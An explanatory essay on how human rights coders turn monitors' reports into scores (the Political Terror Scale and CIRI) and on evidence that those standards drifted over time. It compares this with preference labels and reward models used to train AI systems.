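# Changing standards in human rights coding and what they imply for AI preference labels

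## How are state abuses and AI answers turned into scores?

In human rights measurement, a part of political science, researchers turn written accounts of how governments treat people into numbers. With a score for every country in every year, they can check whether democracies torture less than dictatorships, or whether signing a treaty changes how governments behave. AI developers do something similar when they ask people to judge a model's answers and then train the model on those judgements. Both tasks rely on normative labelers, which are people or models that judge cases against a standard of acceptable conduct. They include human rights coders, raters of AI answers and AI models used in place of those raters. The standard can change while the labels keep the same names. A country that scores 3 in 1985 and again in 2010 may have behaved the same in both years, or it may have improved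 while coders came to expect more. Political scientists have argued for more than a decade about which of these happened in their data.

Scoring has two stages. First, monitors, which are organisations that investigate abuses, publish yearly reports on individual countries. The most important ones for scoring are the US State Department and two campaigning organisations, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. They draw on witnesses, victims, official documents and the work of smaller local groups. Coders, who are researchers and often students, then read each report and give it a number under written rules, without investigating anything themselves. Because coders must presume that a report is accurate and complete, Wood and Gibney (2010) accept in *The Political Terror Scale (PTS)* that any bias in the reports should turn up in the scores.

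### The Political Terror Scale

A group at Purdue University created the Political Terror Scale (PTS) in the early 1980s and scored fifty-nine countries for 1976 to 1983. Mark Gibney took over in 1984 and now directs it with Peter Haschke at the University of North Carolina, Asheville. *The Political Terror Scale (PTS) Codebook* (Haschke, 2025) defines "terror" as violations of people's physical integrity by agents of the state, inside the state's own territory, in a particular year. The term does not mean terrorism here. It includes torture, beatings, killings, disappearances, arbitrary arrest and political imprisonment, but excludes gang violence and executions after trials that meet international standards. It also excludes what soldiers do abroad, although the project's researchers write in the Political Terror Scale's *Frequently Asked Questions* that they cannot simply ignore Guantánamo.

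A good score therefore doesn't mean that a country is free. The Soviet Union got a 2 or a 3 in every year of the early 1980s. Wood and Gibney's explanation is that close surveillance and the mass violence of earlier decades had left the state with little need for open violence.

The five levels are lightly adapted from a scale in the 1980 yearbook of Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom. The table describes each level in plain words and gives the Political Terror Scale's published count of reports at that level for 2024.

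| Level | Conditions | State Department | Amnesty | Human Rights Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secure rule of law; nobody goes to prison for their views; torture is rare | 65 | 32 | 7 |
| 2 | A few people go to prison for peaceful politics; torture and beatings are exceptional | 46 | 40 | 21 |
| 3 | Political imprisonment is extensive; political murder and brutality may be common | 50 | 46 | 37 |
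| 4 | Murder, disappearance and torture are a common part of life, mainly for people active in politics | 24 | 19 | 26 |
| 5 | The same terror reaches the whole population | 13 | 16 | 13 |
| All reports | | 198 | 153 | 104 |

The three columns don't all cover the same countries. Human Rights Watch writes about roughly half as many countries as the State Department does, and presumably skips many that have few abuses, which would partly explain why so few of its reports are scored at level 1.

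A coder checks whether each allegation in a report describes a violation of physical integrity committed by a state agent, on the state's territory, in the year the report covers. In the State Department's report on Turkey for 2019, for example, the coder counts complaints of torture that a Turkish human rights association received during 2019, but not the 31 complaints of abuse in custody that the interior ministry received in 2018, even though the minister disclosed them in December 2019.

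The coder makes one overall judgement from what is left, weighing scope (the types of abuse, with a killing counting for more than an arbitrary arrest), intensity (how often abuse happens) and range (how much of the population it affects, and how selectively). There is no formula for combining the three. Wood and Gibney think it is largely inappropriate to say how many imprisonments equal one killing, and they want common sense to override a mechanical reading. Rwanda in 1994 scored 5 although the killers targeted one group rather than the whole population.

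A country's score depends a good deal on how monitors word their reports. The Political Terror Scale's *Documentation* ranks "reports" of torture as less serious than "widespread" torture, and "widespread" as less serious than "systematic". Coders must ignore anything they know about the country from other sources. If they hesitate between a 2 and a 3, the country gets the 2. A monitor's choice of adjective can therefore move a country by a level, and the coder cannot check whether the adjective was fair.

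At least two coders read each report separately. According to Haschke, they agree exactly in about 80% of cases. They discuss the rest, and if they still differ, a third coder breaks the tie, which Wood and Gibney said happened once or twice a year. In some rounds, the project has instead had three coders read every report from the start and sent disagreements back for a second or third reading.

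Each monitor's reports get their own score, and the scores can differ for the same country in the same year. The Political Terror Scale's *Coding Examples* include Cambodia in 2001. The State Department passage describes killings by soldiers and police, along with credible reports of torture in custody, and the report scored a 3. The Amnesty passage is about refugees from Vietnam whom Cambodia forced back across the border, and that report scored a 2. The scores can differ like this without either coder having made a mistake. For the 2006 reports, the Amnesty and State Department scores matched in two thirds of cases, and when the scores differ, they almost always differ by one level.

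### CIRI and its successor

David Cingranelli and David Richards built the main alternative to the PTS, the CIRI Human Rights Data Project. CIRI coders score four physical integrity rights separately, rather than forming one impression as PTS coders do: freedom from torture, extrajudicial killing, political imprisonment and disappearance. Each right gets 0 if the abuse is frequent, 1 if it is occasional and 2 if there is none. The four scores are added to give an index from 0 to 8. Higher values mean more respect for rights, according to the index's entry in the *Variable* pages of the Quality of Government Institute (QoG) in Gothenburg, which redistributes the data. On the PTS, higher values mean more abuse. QoG's *Variable* entry for extrajudicial killing defines a 2 as killings that "have not occurred / unreported", so a government that successfully hides its killings gets the same score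 as one that kills nobody.

CIRI's coders use counts where a report has them. Fifty or more confirmed cases of torture in a year are coded as frequent, and one to forty-nine as occasional. Most reports give no counts, so coders usually rely on words such as "widespread" and "routine". Wood and Gibney, who run the rival Political Terror Scale (PTS), object that the reports aren't precise enough to support such thresholds. They add that fifty cases in China count the same as fifty in São Tomé, and that a state which tortures fifty people scores the same as one which tortures fifty thousand. Adding CIRI's scores for separate abuses into one index can also give odd results. In 1991 the United Kingdom had the best possible PTS score but a 4 out of 8 from CIRI, the same as Uganda and Bangladesh. Cingranelli and Richards (2010), in *The Cingranelli and Richards (CIRI) Human Rights Data Project*,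 answer that users can separate the index into its components, and that its more transparent rules make it easier for outsiders to replicate.

Both sides have a point, but their disagreement matters less for trends over time than it might seem, because both projects score largely the same reports. Their scores rank countries in broadly similar order. Wood and Gibney found a rank correlation of about 0.73 between CIRI and the State Department version of the PTS, and 0.65 between CIRI and the Amnesty version. If the reports changed in character over the decades, both scales would probably share the resulting error, and agreement between them would not reveal it.

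CIRI's data end with the year 2011. The University of Rhode Island (2022) announced a successor, CIRIGHTS, in December 2022. Mark, Filippov and Cingranelli (2024) explain in *CIRIGHTS* that they extended the scores through 2021, included every country and added many rights, several of them for workers. QoG's copy of the physical integrity index now runs from 1981 to 2022. At least two people score each right, and a principal investigator settles any disagreements they cannot resolve. The team also updated the scoring guidelines to follow international law and the newer topics in the reports, and corrected some old scores. They give the example of free speech, where they made a sensible, deliberate change of standard by having scorers consider restrictions on social media that CIRI had no rule for.

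The Political Terror Scale (PTS) has continued without a break, and its September 2025 release includes scores based on Amnesty and State Department reports for 1976 to 2024 and Human Rights Watch reports for 2013 to 2024.

### A flat trend, and coders who agree

In *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, Fariss (2014) averaged all countries' scores for each year and found that the averages stayed essentially level on both the PTS (1976–2010) and CIRI (1981–2010). Over the same decades, electoral democracy and human rights norms spread, and monitoring improved. Researchers had long found that democracies abuse their people less, so one would expect the averages to show some improvement.

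Conduct may really have stagnated. Wood, who spent years reading the reports and assigning the scores, wrote that the work makes him sceptical of any claim of broad global improvement. Fariss argues instead that conduct improved while monitors held states to a stricter standard, so the two changes cancelled out in the average score. He calls the PTS and CIRI standards-based data because coders score them from reports that monitors wrote in a particular year, and nobody revises the 1982 report when new evidence about 1982 emerges. Fariss considers such scores quite useful for comparing countries within a year, but he distrusts comparisons between years.

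Agreement between coders doesn't show that the standard is firm, because the agreement figures compare people who read the same report at about the same time. Wood and Gibney reported a reliability above 0.85 among the principal coders over five years. The 80% rate of exact matches is also well above chance, since two people who picked levels at random, in the proportions of the State Department column for 2024, would match on only about a quarter of reports. Krippendorff, in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes replicability from stability. Replicability is whether different coders, working independently under the same instructions, produce the same data from the same documents. Stability is whether a coder who goes back to the same documents later produces the same data again.

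Suppose two coders in 1985 both give a report a 2, and two coders in 2005 both give the same text a 3. The coders in each year agree perfectly, but the label has moved by a whole level. This is an example of drift, a change over time in the label that the same conduct or text would receive. Measuring agreement within either year can't reveal drift, because the coders being compared have shifted together. Wood and Gibney point to continuity of staff as a protection, and Gibney himself has been coding since 1984. Continuity helps prevent drift caused by turnover, but one person's sense of what is normal can also shift over twenty-five years.

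Drift can also start in the reports, before anyone codes them. If a monitor in 2005 would describe the same conduct in more detail or in harsher words than a monitor in 1985 did, coders whose standards haven't changed will give it a worse score in 2005, and they will agree with each other. Agreement statistics compare coders' scores for the same report, so they can't detect changes in how reports are written. Finding out whether coders' standards have changed requires having them score old reports again, but that wouldn't test whether the monitors' standards have changed.

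### Preference labels and reward models

Raters usually judge AI answers by comparing them. A developer has a model write two answers to a prompt (a question or request), and a rater reads both and uses written guidelines to pick the better one. That choice is a preference label. The rater may be a contractor, a specialist or another AI model working from written principles. Developers use the labels to train models and to test them, for instance by counting how often raters prefer a new model's answers to an old one's.

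People cannot read every answer a model produces in training, so developers commonly train a second model to predict what the raters would choose. This is the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The usual way to connect the numbers to the choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

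If both answers have the same r, the predicted chance is 50%. If A is ahead by 1, the chance is about 73%, and by 2, about 88%. The reward model's parameters start out more or less arbitrary. Training goes through many thousands of labelled pairs and, for each one, adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The developer then trains the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Some methods skip the separate reward model and fit the main model to the preferences directly.

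The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every answer's score leaves each predicted choice unchanged. An r of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself. The comparisons also don't show what score an answer needs to be acceptable, since a rater can prefer A to B while thinking both are terrible.

In an absolute rating, the rater sees only one answer and says whether it is harmful or gives it a mark from 1 to 5. To do that she needs a cut point, a position on the scale from harmless to harmful where one label changes to the next. Developers also collect absolute ratings, typically to build content filters or to measure how often a model breaks a rule.

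The PTS and CIRI are absolute ratings in this sense. A PTS coder who reads the State Department's report on Jordan has to decide whether the country belongs at level 2 or level 3, so she needs some idea of where level 2 ends. If she were giving a preference label instead, she would read the reports on Jordan and Chad together and say which describes the worse abuse. She could do that without any view on where the levels begin.

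## Why would the standard behind the scores change?

Fariss uses the term "standard of accountability" for the expectations by which monitors hold states responsible for repression. He argues that this standard became stricter because monitors looked harder for abuse, looked in more places, and classified more acts as abuse.

Monitors get more information about abuse when they look harder or in more places. Imagine a country whose police beat a hundred detainees in 1985 and another hundred in 2005. A monitor confirms ten of the beatings in 1985. By 2005 local lawyers are collecting testimony, and the monitor confirms sixty. CIRI codes fifty or more confirmed cases as frequent torture, so the country's score gets worse even though the police behaved the same way. This is an information effect, a change in scores that comes from more or better information. Classifying more acts as abuse is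 a change of norm. In this example, that would happen if the monitor knew about all hundred beatings in each year, but its staff called them rough treatment in 1985 and torture in 2005.

Missing information and a changed standard need different remedies. If historians later find the ninety beatings missing from the 1985 report, researchers can rescore that year, and hardly anyone would prefer the old score. But no archive can settle whether what people called rough treatment in 1985 was torture, so someone has to pick a standard and apply it to both years. Earlier work on human rights scores often conflated problems of this kind, and in *What bias?* Haschke and Arnon (2020) try to separate the types of bias involved.

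### Monitors learned more

The political scientists Ann Marie Clark and Kathryn Sikkink collected much of the evidence for information effects. Their *Information Effects and Human Rights Data* (2010), a draft of an article they published in 2013, describes how the monitors grew. In the early 1970s one person at the State Department was responsible for human rights. The department had twenty professional posts for human rights by the end of the Carter administration, and its human rights bureau had more than a hundred staff by the end of the Clinton administration. Amnesty grew from 40 staff in 1976 to 150 in 1981. Both monitors also rely on local groups, and in Latin America the number of domestic human rights organisations rose from 220 to 550 between 1981 and 1990. Sikkink and Margaret Keck had earlier described an "information paradox", in which campaigners who succeed in documenting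 abuse can make it look as if abuse is increasing.

Clark and Sikkink tested whether longer reports get worse scores. A bad year gives a monitor more to write about, so length and score would be related even without an information effect. They therefore used the score from the other monitor's report as a rough substitute for a measure of actual conduct. They estimated how much worse a Latin American country scores on Amnesty's report when that report is longer, after accounting for its State Department score for the same year, its Amnesty score the year before, and any lasting differences between countries. Then they swapped the two monitors and repeated the estimate.

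In both cases, longer reports got slightly worse scores. A hundred extra words in an Amnesty entry was associated with a score just under 0.01 worse on a scale from 0 to 1, where one PTS level is 0.25. A thousand extra words, which would nearly double an average entry, corresponds to about a third of a level. The effect per word was more than twenty times smaller for the State Department. Its Latin American entries grew by about 344 words a year between 1981 and 2006, or about 8,600 words in total, which corresponds to only an eighth of a level at the estimated rate. Amnesty's entries showed no growth over the period.

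Report length alone therefore explains very little of any long-run change in the scores. But the test could have missed a larger effect. It uses the other monitor's score as a substitute for conduct, so if both monitors became stricter together, the regression would not pick up the change they shared. The test could also have found an effect that isn't there, since that score captures conduct only roughly and some reports may be long because the year was bad.

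CIRI's scores were worse when Amnesty's reports were longer, but had no significant relation to the length of State Department reports. This was surprising because Clark and Sikkink took the State Department reports to be CIRI's main source. It would be less surprising if, as Fariss says, CIRI's coders give Amnesty's information precedence over the State Department's.

### The scores beside the truth commissions

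A better check is to compare the scores with what investigators later found. Truth commissions are official inquiries into past abuses, usually after a dictatorship or a war. Clark and Sikkink used the commissions' findings for Argentina, Chile, El Salvador, Guatemala and Peru, which rest on lists of named victims with dates, so they could count killings and disappearances by year. When they charted these counts against the PTS and CIRI scores, the counts rose and fell in sharp spikes, while the scores changed gradually and stayed bad for years after the killing had subsided, a pattern they call stickiness.

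Guatemala is the extreme case. Its commission documented 23,671 arbitrary executions and 6,159 disappearances and put total deaths at up to 200,000. Most of the violations it documented took place between 1980 and 1983, when the army carried out a genocide against the Mayan population. The PTS score from Amnesty's reports was 5 in every year from 1977 to 1985, so it did not change when the genocide began or ended. The score from the State Department's reports was 4 throughout the genocide and, apart from an occasional 5, stayed there until 1997.

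A country can improve greatly and still score in the worst category, partly because Level 5 and CIRI's category for fifty or more cases have no upper limit. This would happen even if every monitor and coder had kept the same standard since 1976. Clark and Sikkink also suspect that a country with a terrible past continues to attract close attention because of its reputation.

Changes in the information available to monitors probably contributed as well, since they had the fewest local sources in Guatemala when the army was killing the most people. Two of the country's most prominent human rights groups had to close during the worst of the violence, and effective local groups could work again only from the mid-1980s. The Catholic archbishop's human rights office, which became the most important of them, opened in 1990.

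This evidence is limited because Clark and Sikkink judged the charts by eye and all five countries went through exceptionally lethal periods. The commissions' yearly figures cover only deaths and disappearances, while the scores also include torture and political imprisonment. If the police kept torturing people after the massacres ended, a bad score was correct. Still, I expect the same bias in any country that emerges from mass violence, and Clark and Sikkink conclude that both scales are less likely to register improvement than deterioration.

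Brazil shows the problem in a country without a genocide. The military ruled until 1985, and a Brazilian government commission later found that most of the state's killings and disappearances of political opponents happened between 1971 and 1974, that they were rare after 1979, and that they had stopped by 1985. Yet Brazil's average PTS score, where higher is worse, was 3 in the 1970s and 1980s, 4 in the 1990s and 3.9 in the 2000s, so the country scored about one level worse in its first two full decades of democracy.

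The early reports described serious abuses. In 1976 Amnesty listed 800 political prisoners, four deaths in custody, 23 disappeared people and systematic torture, and the report scored a 3. The State Department's 1987 report, which scored a 4, concerned peasants in land disputes, Indigenous people and ordinary criminal suspects whom the police beat or killed. The department wrote that these abuses were not new, although apparently more frequent, and that they had received attention because local organisations and the press had become more assertive. Clark and Sikkink think it quite possible that the police were just as violent under the generals and that nobody documented it. They have no figures for police killings in the 1970s, so they cannot rule out a real increase. If the police were just as violent then, the later scores are accurate and the 1970s scores are too lenient.

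### Monitors counted more acts as abuse

The norm also changed in the Brazil case. By 1987 Amnesty was criticising the authorities for failing to investigate murders by landowners' hired gunmen, whereas its earlier work had concentrated on what officials did themselves. Fariss recounts that in the 1960s and 1970s, Amnesty's focus on political prisoners kept it from reporting killings outside prisons. It did not document disappearances in Guatemala until 1976, although state agents there had been making opponents disappear for years.

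The European Court of Human Rights changed its classifications too. In *Selmouni v. France* (1999), it found that a man whom French police had beaten in custody had suffered torture. The judges wrote that acts they had once classified as inhuman and degrading treatment could count as torture in future, because human rights protection now required an "increasingly high standard". This is unusually direct evidence, since the court itself said it was raising the standard. But the judgment doesn't show when, or how far, the monitors at Amnesty and the State Department changed their own use of the word.

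Fariss suggests that monitors might keep raising their standards because analysts judge a "good" record against the status quo. When most countries improve, a country that stays the same begins to look worse. Campaigners also press for further reforms once a government has stopped the worst abuses. In the extreme case, monitors would be grading on a curve, and average scores would stay flat however much conduct improved.

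CIRI gives Sweden in 2011 the same torture score as Guatemala in 1983, although the two governments clearly did not treat prisoners alike. The shared score doesn't prove that the standard changed, because CIRI has only three levels for torture, so some very different countries will inevitably get the same score. Complaints about Swedish police in 2011 were also far easier to document than events in a Mayan village in 1983, because Sweden had open institutions and a free press.

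### What the texts show

Researchers have also looked for the change in the reports themselves. In *The Politics of Scrutiny in Human Rights Monitoring*, Bagozzi and Berliner (2016) were concerned that formal and informal pressures on monitors may affect which subjects monitors consider worth scrutinising. Bagozzi and Berliner applied topic models to 6,298 State Department reports. A topic model groups words that tend to occur together into themes, so researchers can measure how much space each theme gets and whether that varies with circumstances.

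Park, Greene and Colaresi (2020), in *Human Rights are (Increasingly) Plural*, measured how many separate rights the State Department judged. They trained a program to recognise rights from the wording of paragraphs in the 2015 and 2016 reports, whose detailed headings show which right each paragraph is about. They then ran it on reports back to 1977, which let them find discussions of a right from before it had its own heading. Corruption, for example, got a section only in 2005, but earlier reports often discussed it under arbitrary arrest or unfair trials.

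A right counted as present in a given year if the program found, on average, at least one paragraph about it per country. Two rights met that test in 1977, and 62 did in 2014. Much of the growth came from dividing older categories into finer ones. Some must also come from longer reports, because a short report has fewer paragraphs to spread over 62 subjects. A program trained on 2015 wording may also miss the same subject in 1977 wording.

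The tone of the reports did not become clearly harsher. Park and colleagues measured it by counting positive and negative words and by using a trained classifier. The word counts showed a very slight decline, mostly before 1985, but the classifier, which they consider more accurate, didn't show the same pattern. They argue that this fits Fariss's theory, because the overall tone can stay level if governments improve on the rights that monitors criticised first and monitors then turn to rights where governments still do badly. That is plausible, but the tone would also stay level if neither conduct nor standards had changed, so we can't use it to tell which explanation is right.

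David Richards, one of CIRI's creators, replied to Clark and Sikkink in *The Myth of Information Effects in Human Rights Data* (2016). According to Park and colleagues, he counted the reports' subsections and argued that a growing total word count is not definitive evidence of information effects or of bias in the scores. The objection has merit. If the State Department adds ten pages on corruption and working conditions, which neither the PTS nor CIRI's physical integrity index covers, the report gets longer, but a coder who follows the rules has no new reason to give a worse score. The same is true of added text about most of the 62 rights that Park and colleagues found.

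The objection would fail if the sections that coders do use had grown as well. Fariss gives the figures for one country, Guatemala:

| Year | Words in torture section | Words in whole report | Torture section's share | CIRI torture code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 329 | 3,930 | 8% | 0 (frequent) |
| 1991 | 562 | 5,768 | 10% | 1 (some) |
| 2001 | 3,669 | 32,064 | 11% | 0 (frequent) |

In Guatemala the torture section grew elevenfold and the whole report eightfold, so new subjects elsewhere in the report don't explain the growth. The codes are harder to interpret. A section of 329 words received the worst code in 1981, and a longer one received a milder code in 1991, so length doesn't determine the score. By 2001 the torture code had gone from "some" to "frequent", which is surprising because Guatemala's civil war had ended five years earlier. Fariss suggests that the cause could be more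 detailed information, more organisations working in the country or a stricter norm, but the figures can't show which. The example may also exaggerate how much reports grew, since Clark and Sikkink found that the average State Department report was longest in 2001.

So Richards's argument weakens the evidence from word counts more than it weakens the theory. Park and colleagues observe that Fariss's critics have generally attacked his measurement strategy and assumptions without addressing the idea that monitors' expectations changed.

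### Changes made by instruction

The changes described so far were gradual, and no one had to order them, but a government can also change its human rights reports from one year to the next. In its 1982 report on Guatemala, the State Department wrote that urban killings had fallen markedly since General Efraín Ríos Montt took power in a coup, and that the army was paying more attention to the proper treatment of civilians. The truth commission's evidence later showed that 1982 was the worst year of the killing. A secret CIA cable from February 1982, shortly before the coup, had described orders to destroy villages that cooperated with the guerrillas. Clark and Sikkink attribute the report's tone to the Reagan administration, which wanted better relations with Guatemala and expected embassies to fit their reporting to its policy. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government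 for Congress, concluded that the department had excused abuses in Guatemala, El Salvador and the Philippines, although it found the 1989 report on Guatemala more "objective and frank".

In early 2018 it emerged that the first Trump administration had told the department to cut back language on racial, ethnic and sexual discrimination in its country reports and remove sections on family planning. In *How Does the Trump Administration Think about Human Rights?*, Cordell, Clay and colleagues used the reports as evidence of that administration's outlook. The PTS doesn't score the subjects that were cut, so the changes should have had little effect on it.

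The reports for 2024, which the department issued on 12 August 2025, were a much larger break. They were about a third as long as the previous year's, and those on El Salvador and Moldova were more than 75% shorter, according to *State Department slashes its annual reports on human rights*, an analysis by the American public radio network NPR. Editors received an internal memo with instructions to remove every category of violation that the law didn't explicitly require the reports to cover. The subjects removed included unfair trials, government corruption, restrictions on political participation and the harassment of human rights organisations. Inside Climate News (2025) has published the text of the reports from 2016 onward, with code for counting terms in them, so outsiders can check what was removed.

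The department said the "streamlined" reports adhere more closely to what the law requires, and the memo also listed readability as an aim. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, replied that the law requires a "full and complete" account and that the department may not drop major categories. Other critics doubt that the cuts were even-handed. The memo sent the reports on twenty countries, including Israel, Germany and Ukraine, to a political appointee for review. The report on the United Kingdom covered restrictions on speech extensively, while most others had little on the subject. Bibbins Sedaca, in *What to know about the State Department's new Human Rights Reports*, describes the charge that the department played down abuses in some countries and exaggerated them in countries the administration was in conflict with. The New Lines Institute's *2024 U.S. Human Rights Report* adds that the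 department left out established warning signs of mass atrocities.

The memo's most important instruction for the scores is probably that, in the categories that remained, editors should give a single "illustrative incident" of each violation, however widespread it was. A PTS coder can learn almost nothing from one incident about how often abuse happens or how much of the population it affects, and she must choose the milder level when in doubt. A country where police torture thousands of people could therefore get a better score than before, unless the department's staff kept words such as "widespread". According to the executive summary for El Salvador, there were no credible reports of significant abuses.

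### Comparing monitors in the same year

The Political Terror Scale's totals for 2024 don't confirm that the State Department became more lenient, because the monitors cover different countries. The scale puts 32.8% of State Department reports at level 1, against 20.9% of Amnesty's and 6.7% of Human Rights Watch's. But if the State Department covers everywhere that Amnesty does, its reports include 45 additional places, many of them probably small and peaceful. If all 45 were at level 1, the State Department would have only 20 of the shared places at that level, against Amnesty's 32, which would make it stricter than Amnesty. If none were, it would have 65, which would make it much more lenient.

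Similar numbers of reports from each monitor score at the two most severe levels, 4 and 5, with 37 from the State Department, 35 from Amnesty and 39 from Human Rights Watch. The cuts evidently didn't empty those levels. But we can't tell from these totals whether the State Department's scores changed, because the monitors may have differed by just as much in 2023.

The right comparison uses only countries that both monitors cover, and looks at how the gap between their scores changed from 2023 to 2024. As a simplification, treat each score as the sum of the country's conduct and the monitor's standard:

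State Department score = conduct + State Department's standard

Amnesty score = conduct + Amnesty's standard

The State Department and Amnesty are describing the same country in the same year, so subtracting Amnesty's score from the State Department's cancels out the country's conduct and leaves only the difference between their standards. If both gave a country a 3 in 2023, and in 2024 the State Department gave it a 2 while Amnesty gave it a 3 again, the gap went from 0 to −1. An improvement in the country's conduct should have lowered both scores.

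In a single country, that gap could arise by chance or because the monitors wrote about different events, as they did for Cambodia in 2001. A similar shift across a hundred countries in one year would be hard to explain except by a change at one of the monitors. Human Rights Watch's scores can help identify which one, because if they continue to track Amnesty's, the State Department is the one that changed. In this case the memo also suggests that it was the State Department. The Quality of Government Institute lists an update of the PTS data on 11 December 2025. Scores for later years would show whether any shift lasted.

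The comparison works for a sudden break because only one monitor received the instruction. It would not detect the gradual change that Fariss describes. Amnesty and the State Department draw on many of the same local organisations and were exposed to the same changes in human rights norms. If both became stricter by half a level between 1985 and 2005, the gap between them would not have changed.

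## Did the coders change, or the reports they read?

In *What bias?*, Haschke and Arnon separated bias that enters when monitors turn events into reports from bias that enters when coders turn reports into scores. Political scientists now call the first events-to-reports bias and the second reports-to-scores bias. Better information and a stricter use of the word "torture" are both forms of events-to-reports bias, because they change what the coder reads.

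If coders have become harsher, a project can have one team rescore every report since 1976, so that a single standard applies to the whole trend. If the monitors' standards changed, rescoring doesn't help, because nobody can redo the State Department's 1982 monitoring of Guatemala with the expectations of 2015. Fariss's argument also depends partly on whether coders applied their rules consistently, because his correction assumes they did.

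Coders can drift because someone rewrites their rules or because they come to read the same rules differently. CIRIGHTS rewrites its rules openly, and Mark and colleagues keep checking the scores for shifts that might point to a mistake or a bias. Arnon, Haschke and Park say in *The Right Accounting of Wrongs* that the PTS rules have not changed since the early 1980s. That is true of the five levels, but apparently not of everything coders count. In 2010 Wood and Gibney wrote that "harsh" or "life threatening" prison conditions did not affect a country's score. In the 2025 codebook, Haschke includes intentional neglect and the withholding of food and medical care, typically in prisons, and tells coders to count a passage about Honduran prisoners who lacked food and water. A coder in 2010 could perhaps have counted deliberate starvation as ill-treatment anyway, but the wording has become broader.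 By 2016 the State Department's reports also had a subsection on prison conditions with four headings of its own.

### Programs that learned to score reports

Park and colleagues, who counted the rights in the State Department's reports, also devised a test for changes in the scoring. They used classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples which words go with which label. After training on ten years of reports and their PTS scores, a classifier can predict the score of a report it has not seen. If the same wording had always received the same score, the choice of training years should hardly affect the predictions.

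Park and colleagues tested their classifiers on reports for 2006 to 2010, and those trained on older reports were less accurate. Each classifier was about 75% accurate on held-back reports from its own training decade, so later reports were not simply harder to score.

Arnon, Haschke and Park thought this test misrepresented the coders' work. PTS coders score only Section 1 of a State Department report, which covers physical integrity, but the classifiers had used the whole text, including the parts on elections and labour rights. Arnon and colleagues therefore used Section 1 alone and ran a separate test on Amnesty's reports. They trained 29 models, from simple word counters to neural networks, on the reports for 1977–86, then on those for 1978–87, and so on up to 2002–11. They tested all of them on the reports for 2012–16, although the test years for CIRI must have been earlier because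 its scores stop in 2011.

The models became more accurate as the training window moved closer to the test years. Arnon and colleagues describe the gain as 20 to 30 per cent. They appear to mean percentage points rather than a relative increase, because the newest models predicted about 190 to 280 more scores correctly than the oldest ones, and the State Department issued a little under 1,000 reports over the five test years. The result was similar with windows of three, five or seven years. It also held in reverse, when they trained models on recent reports and tested them on reports from around 1980.

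Models trained on the oldest windows also gave recent reports milder PTS scores than the coders did, and this gap shrank as the training years became more recent. Arnon and colleagues take this as a sign that the standard became stricter. But Park and colleagues had found no consistent direction of error in their earlier test, and several of their classifiers predicted worse scores than the coders gave. The two teams used different parts of the reports and different test years, and I wouldn't put much weight on a direction that depends on such choices.

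The classifier's predictions were milder than the coders' scores, which could mean that coders had become harsher, but new vocabulary in the reports could produce the same result even if the coders' standards stayed the same. Suppose reports from the 1980s say that police "tortured" detainees, while reports from the 2010s describe "stress positions" and "sleep deprivation". A coder who has always regarded these practices as torture gives both reports a 4. A classifier trained on the 1980s reports has no examples linking the newer phrases to a 4, so it gives them no weight and predicts a 3. Its predictions are then too mild, and its accuracy falls.

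The reports' vocabulary changed. Park and colleagues looked at which words helped one type of classifier recognise the worst two levels. "According", which often introduces a named source, became more useful over time, as did "raped", "mines" and "displaced", while the vaguer "reported" became less useful. "Regularly" and "routinely", which the PTS rules treat as signs of frequency, kept a modest but steady importance, although "widespread" and "numerous" did not. Most of this looks like a change in what the reports describe and how they cite it.

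Arnon and colleagues doubt that document style explains their results, because official annual reports have an organised structure that rarely changes. But their own appendix shows that Section 1 went from five subsections in 1977 to 28 in 2016, which makes this reason hard to accept.

The classifiers may also have learned to associate particular countries with particular scores. They could use every word in the reports, apparently including the names of countries and their leaders. A classifier trained on 1977–86 may learn that a report containing "Argentina" usually gets a bad score, but by 2012, after almost thirty years of democracy, the name was no longer a good predictor of one. A classifier trained on 2002–11 would learn more recent associations, so it would do better on the test years even if neither the monitors nor the coders had changed. Removing the names, or testing the classifiers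 on countries missing from their training data, would show how much of the gain comes from this.

### Torture and imprisonment, but not killings

Arnon and colleagues ran the test separately for each of CIRI's four physical integrity rights, giving the models only the subsection on that right. Accuracy rose by about 25 to 40 points for torture and political imprisonment but barely changed for killings and disappearances.

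One explanation is that a killing leaves less room for interpretation. A monitor has to decide whether a beating amounts to torture, or whether a detention is political, and those decisions can change with the norm. The structure of the reports also fits this explanation, since the subsections on torture and arrest gained many headings between 1997 and 2016, while those on killings and disappearances each kept a single one. The result for political imprisonment fits poorly with Fariss's model, which treats political imprisonment as the only CIRI item that the changing standard did not affect.

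Accuracy for killings and disappearances may also have stayed flat because of how the scores are distributed. If most countries get the best score for a right, a model can be accurate by predicting that score nearly every time, and the age of its training data makes little difference. Mark and colleagues find that killings and disappearances are among the abuses from which governments protect people best. But this can't be the whole explanation, because political imprisonment is in the same group and accuracy for it rose.

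### Scoring the 2005 reports again

Classifiers can't separate a change in the coders from a change in the reports, because either would change the relation between words and scores. Testing the coders alone requires having them score old reports again, as an AI developer could do with old answers. Arnon and colleagues had coders score old reports again in the autumn of 2016, when the PTS team was scoring the State Department's reports for 2015.

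They mixed in the reports for 2005, which PTS coders had originally scored in 2006. They removed all obvious signs of the year from both sets and assigned the reports to eight coders at random. Each coder received about sixty reports from each year, but never two on the same country. Two or three coders read each report, and the team then settled disagreements in the usual way. The coders knew they were in an experiment and that some reports might be old, but not what the experiment was for.

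Arnon and colleagues chose 2005 as a compromise. Ten years seemed long enough for conditions in many countries to have changed. They had considered reports from the 1980s and 1990s, but feared that the older style and references to the Cold War would reveal when the reports were written. Adding reports from several different years would have given the coders more reading than they could manage.

Both original and new scores were available for 177 reports. Reports on small island states had no original score because the PTS did not yet cover those states in 2005. The table shows how many reports were at each level.

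| PTS level | Scored in 2006 | Scored again in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 42 |
| 2 | 49 | 55 |
| 3 | 49 | 45 |
| 4 | 35 | 28 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Average | 2.56 | 2.45 |

Two thirds of the reports, 118, got the same score both times. In 2016, 21 scored one level worse and 38 scored milder, 36 by one level and two by two levels. The average fell by 0.11, so the 2016 coders were slightly more lenient. One sentence in the appendix says the fall indicates a more stringent standard, but that contradicts the appendix's own definition and counts.

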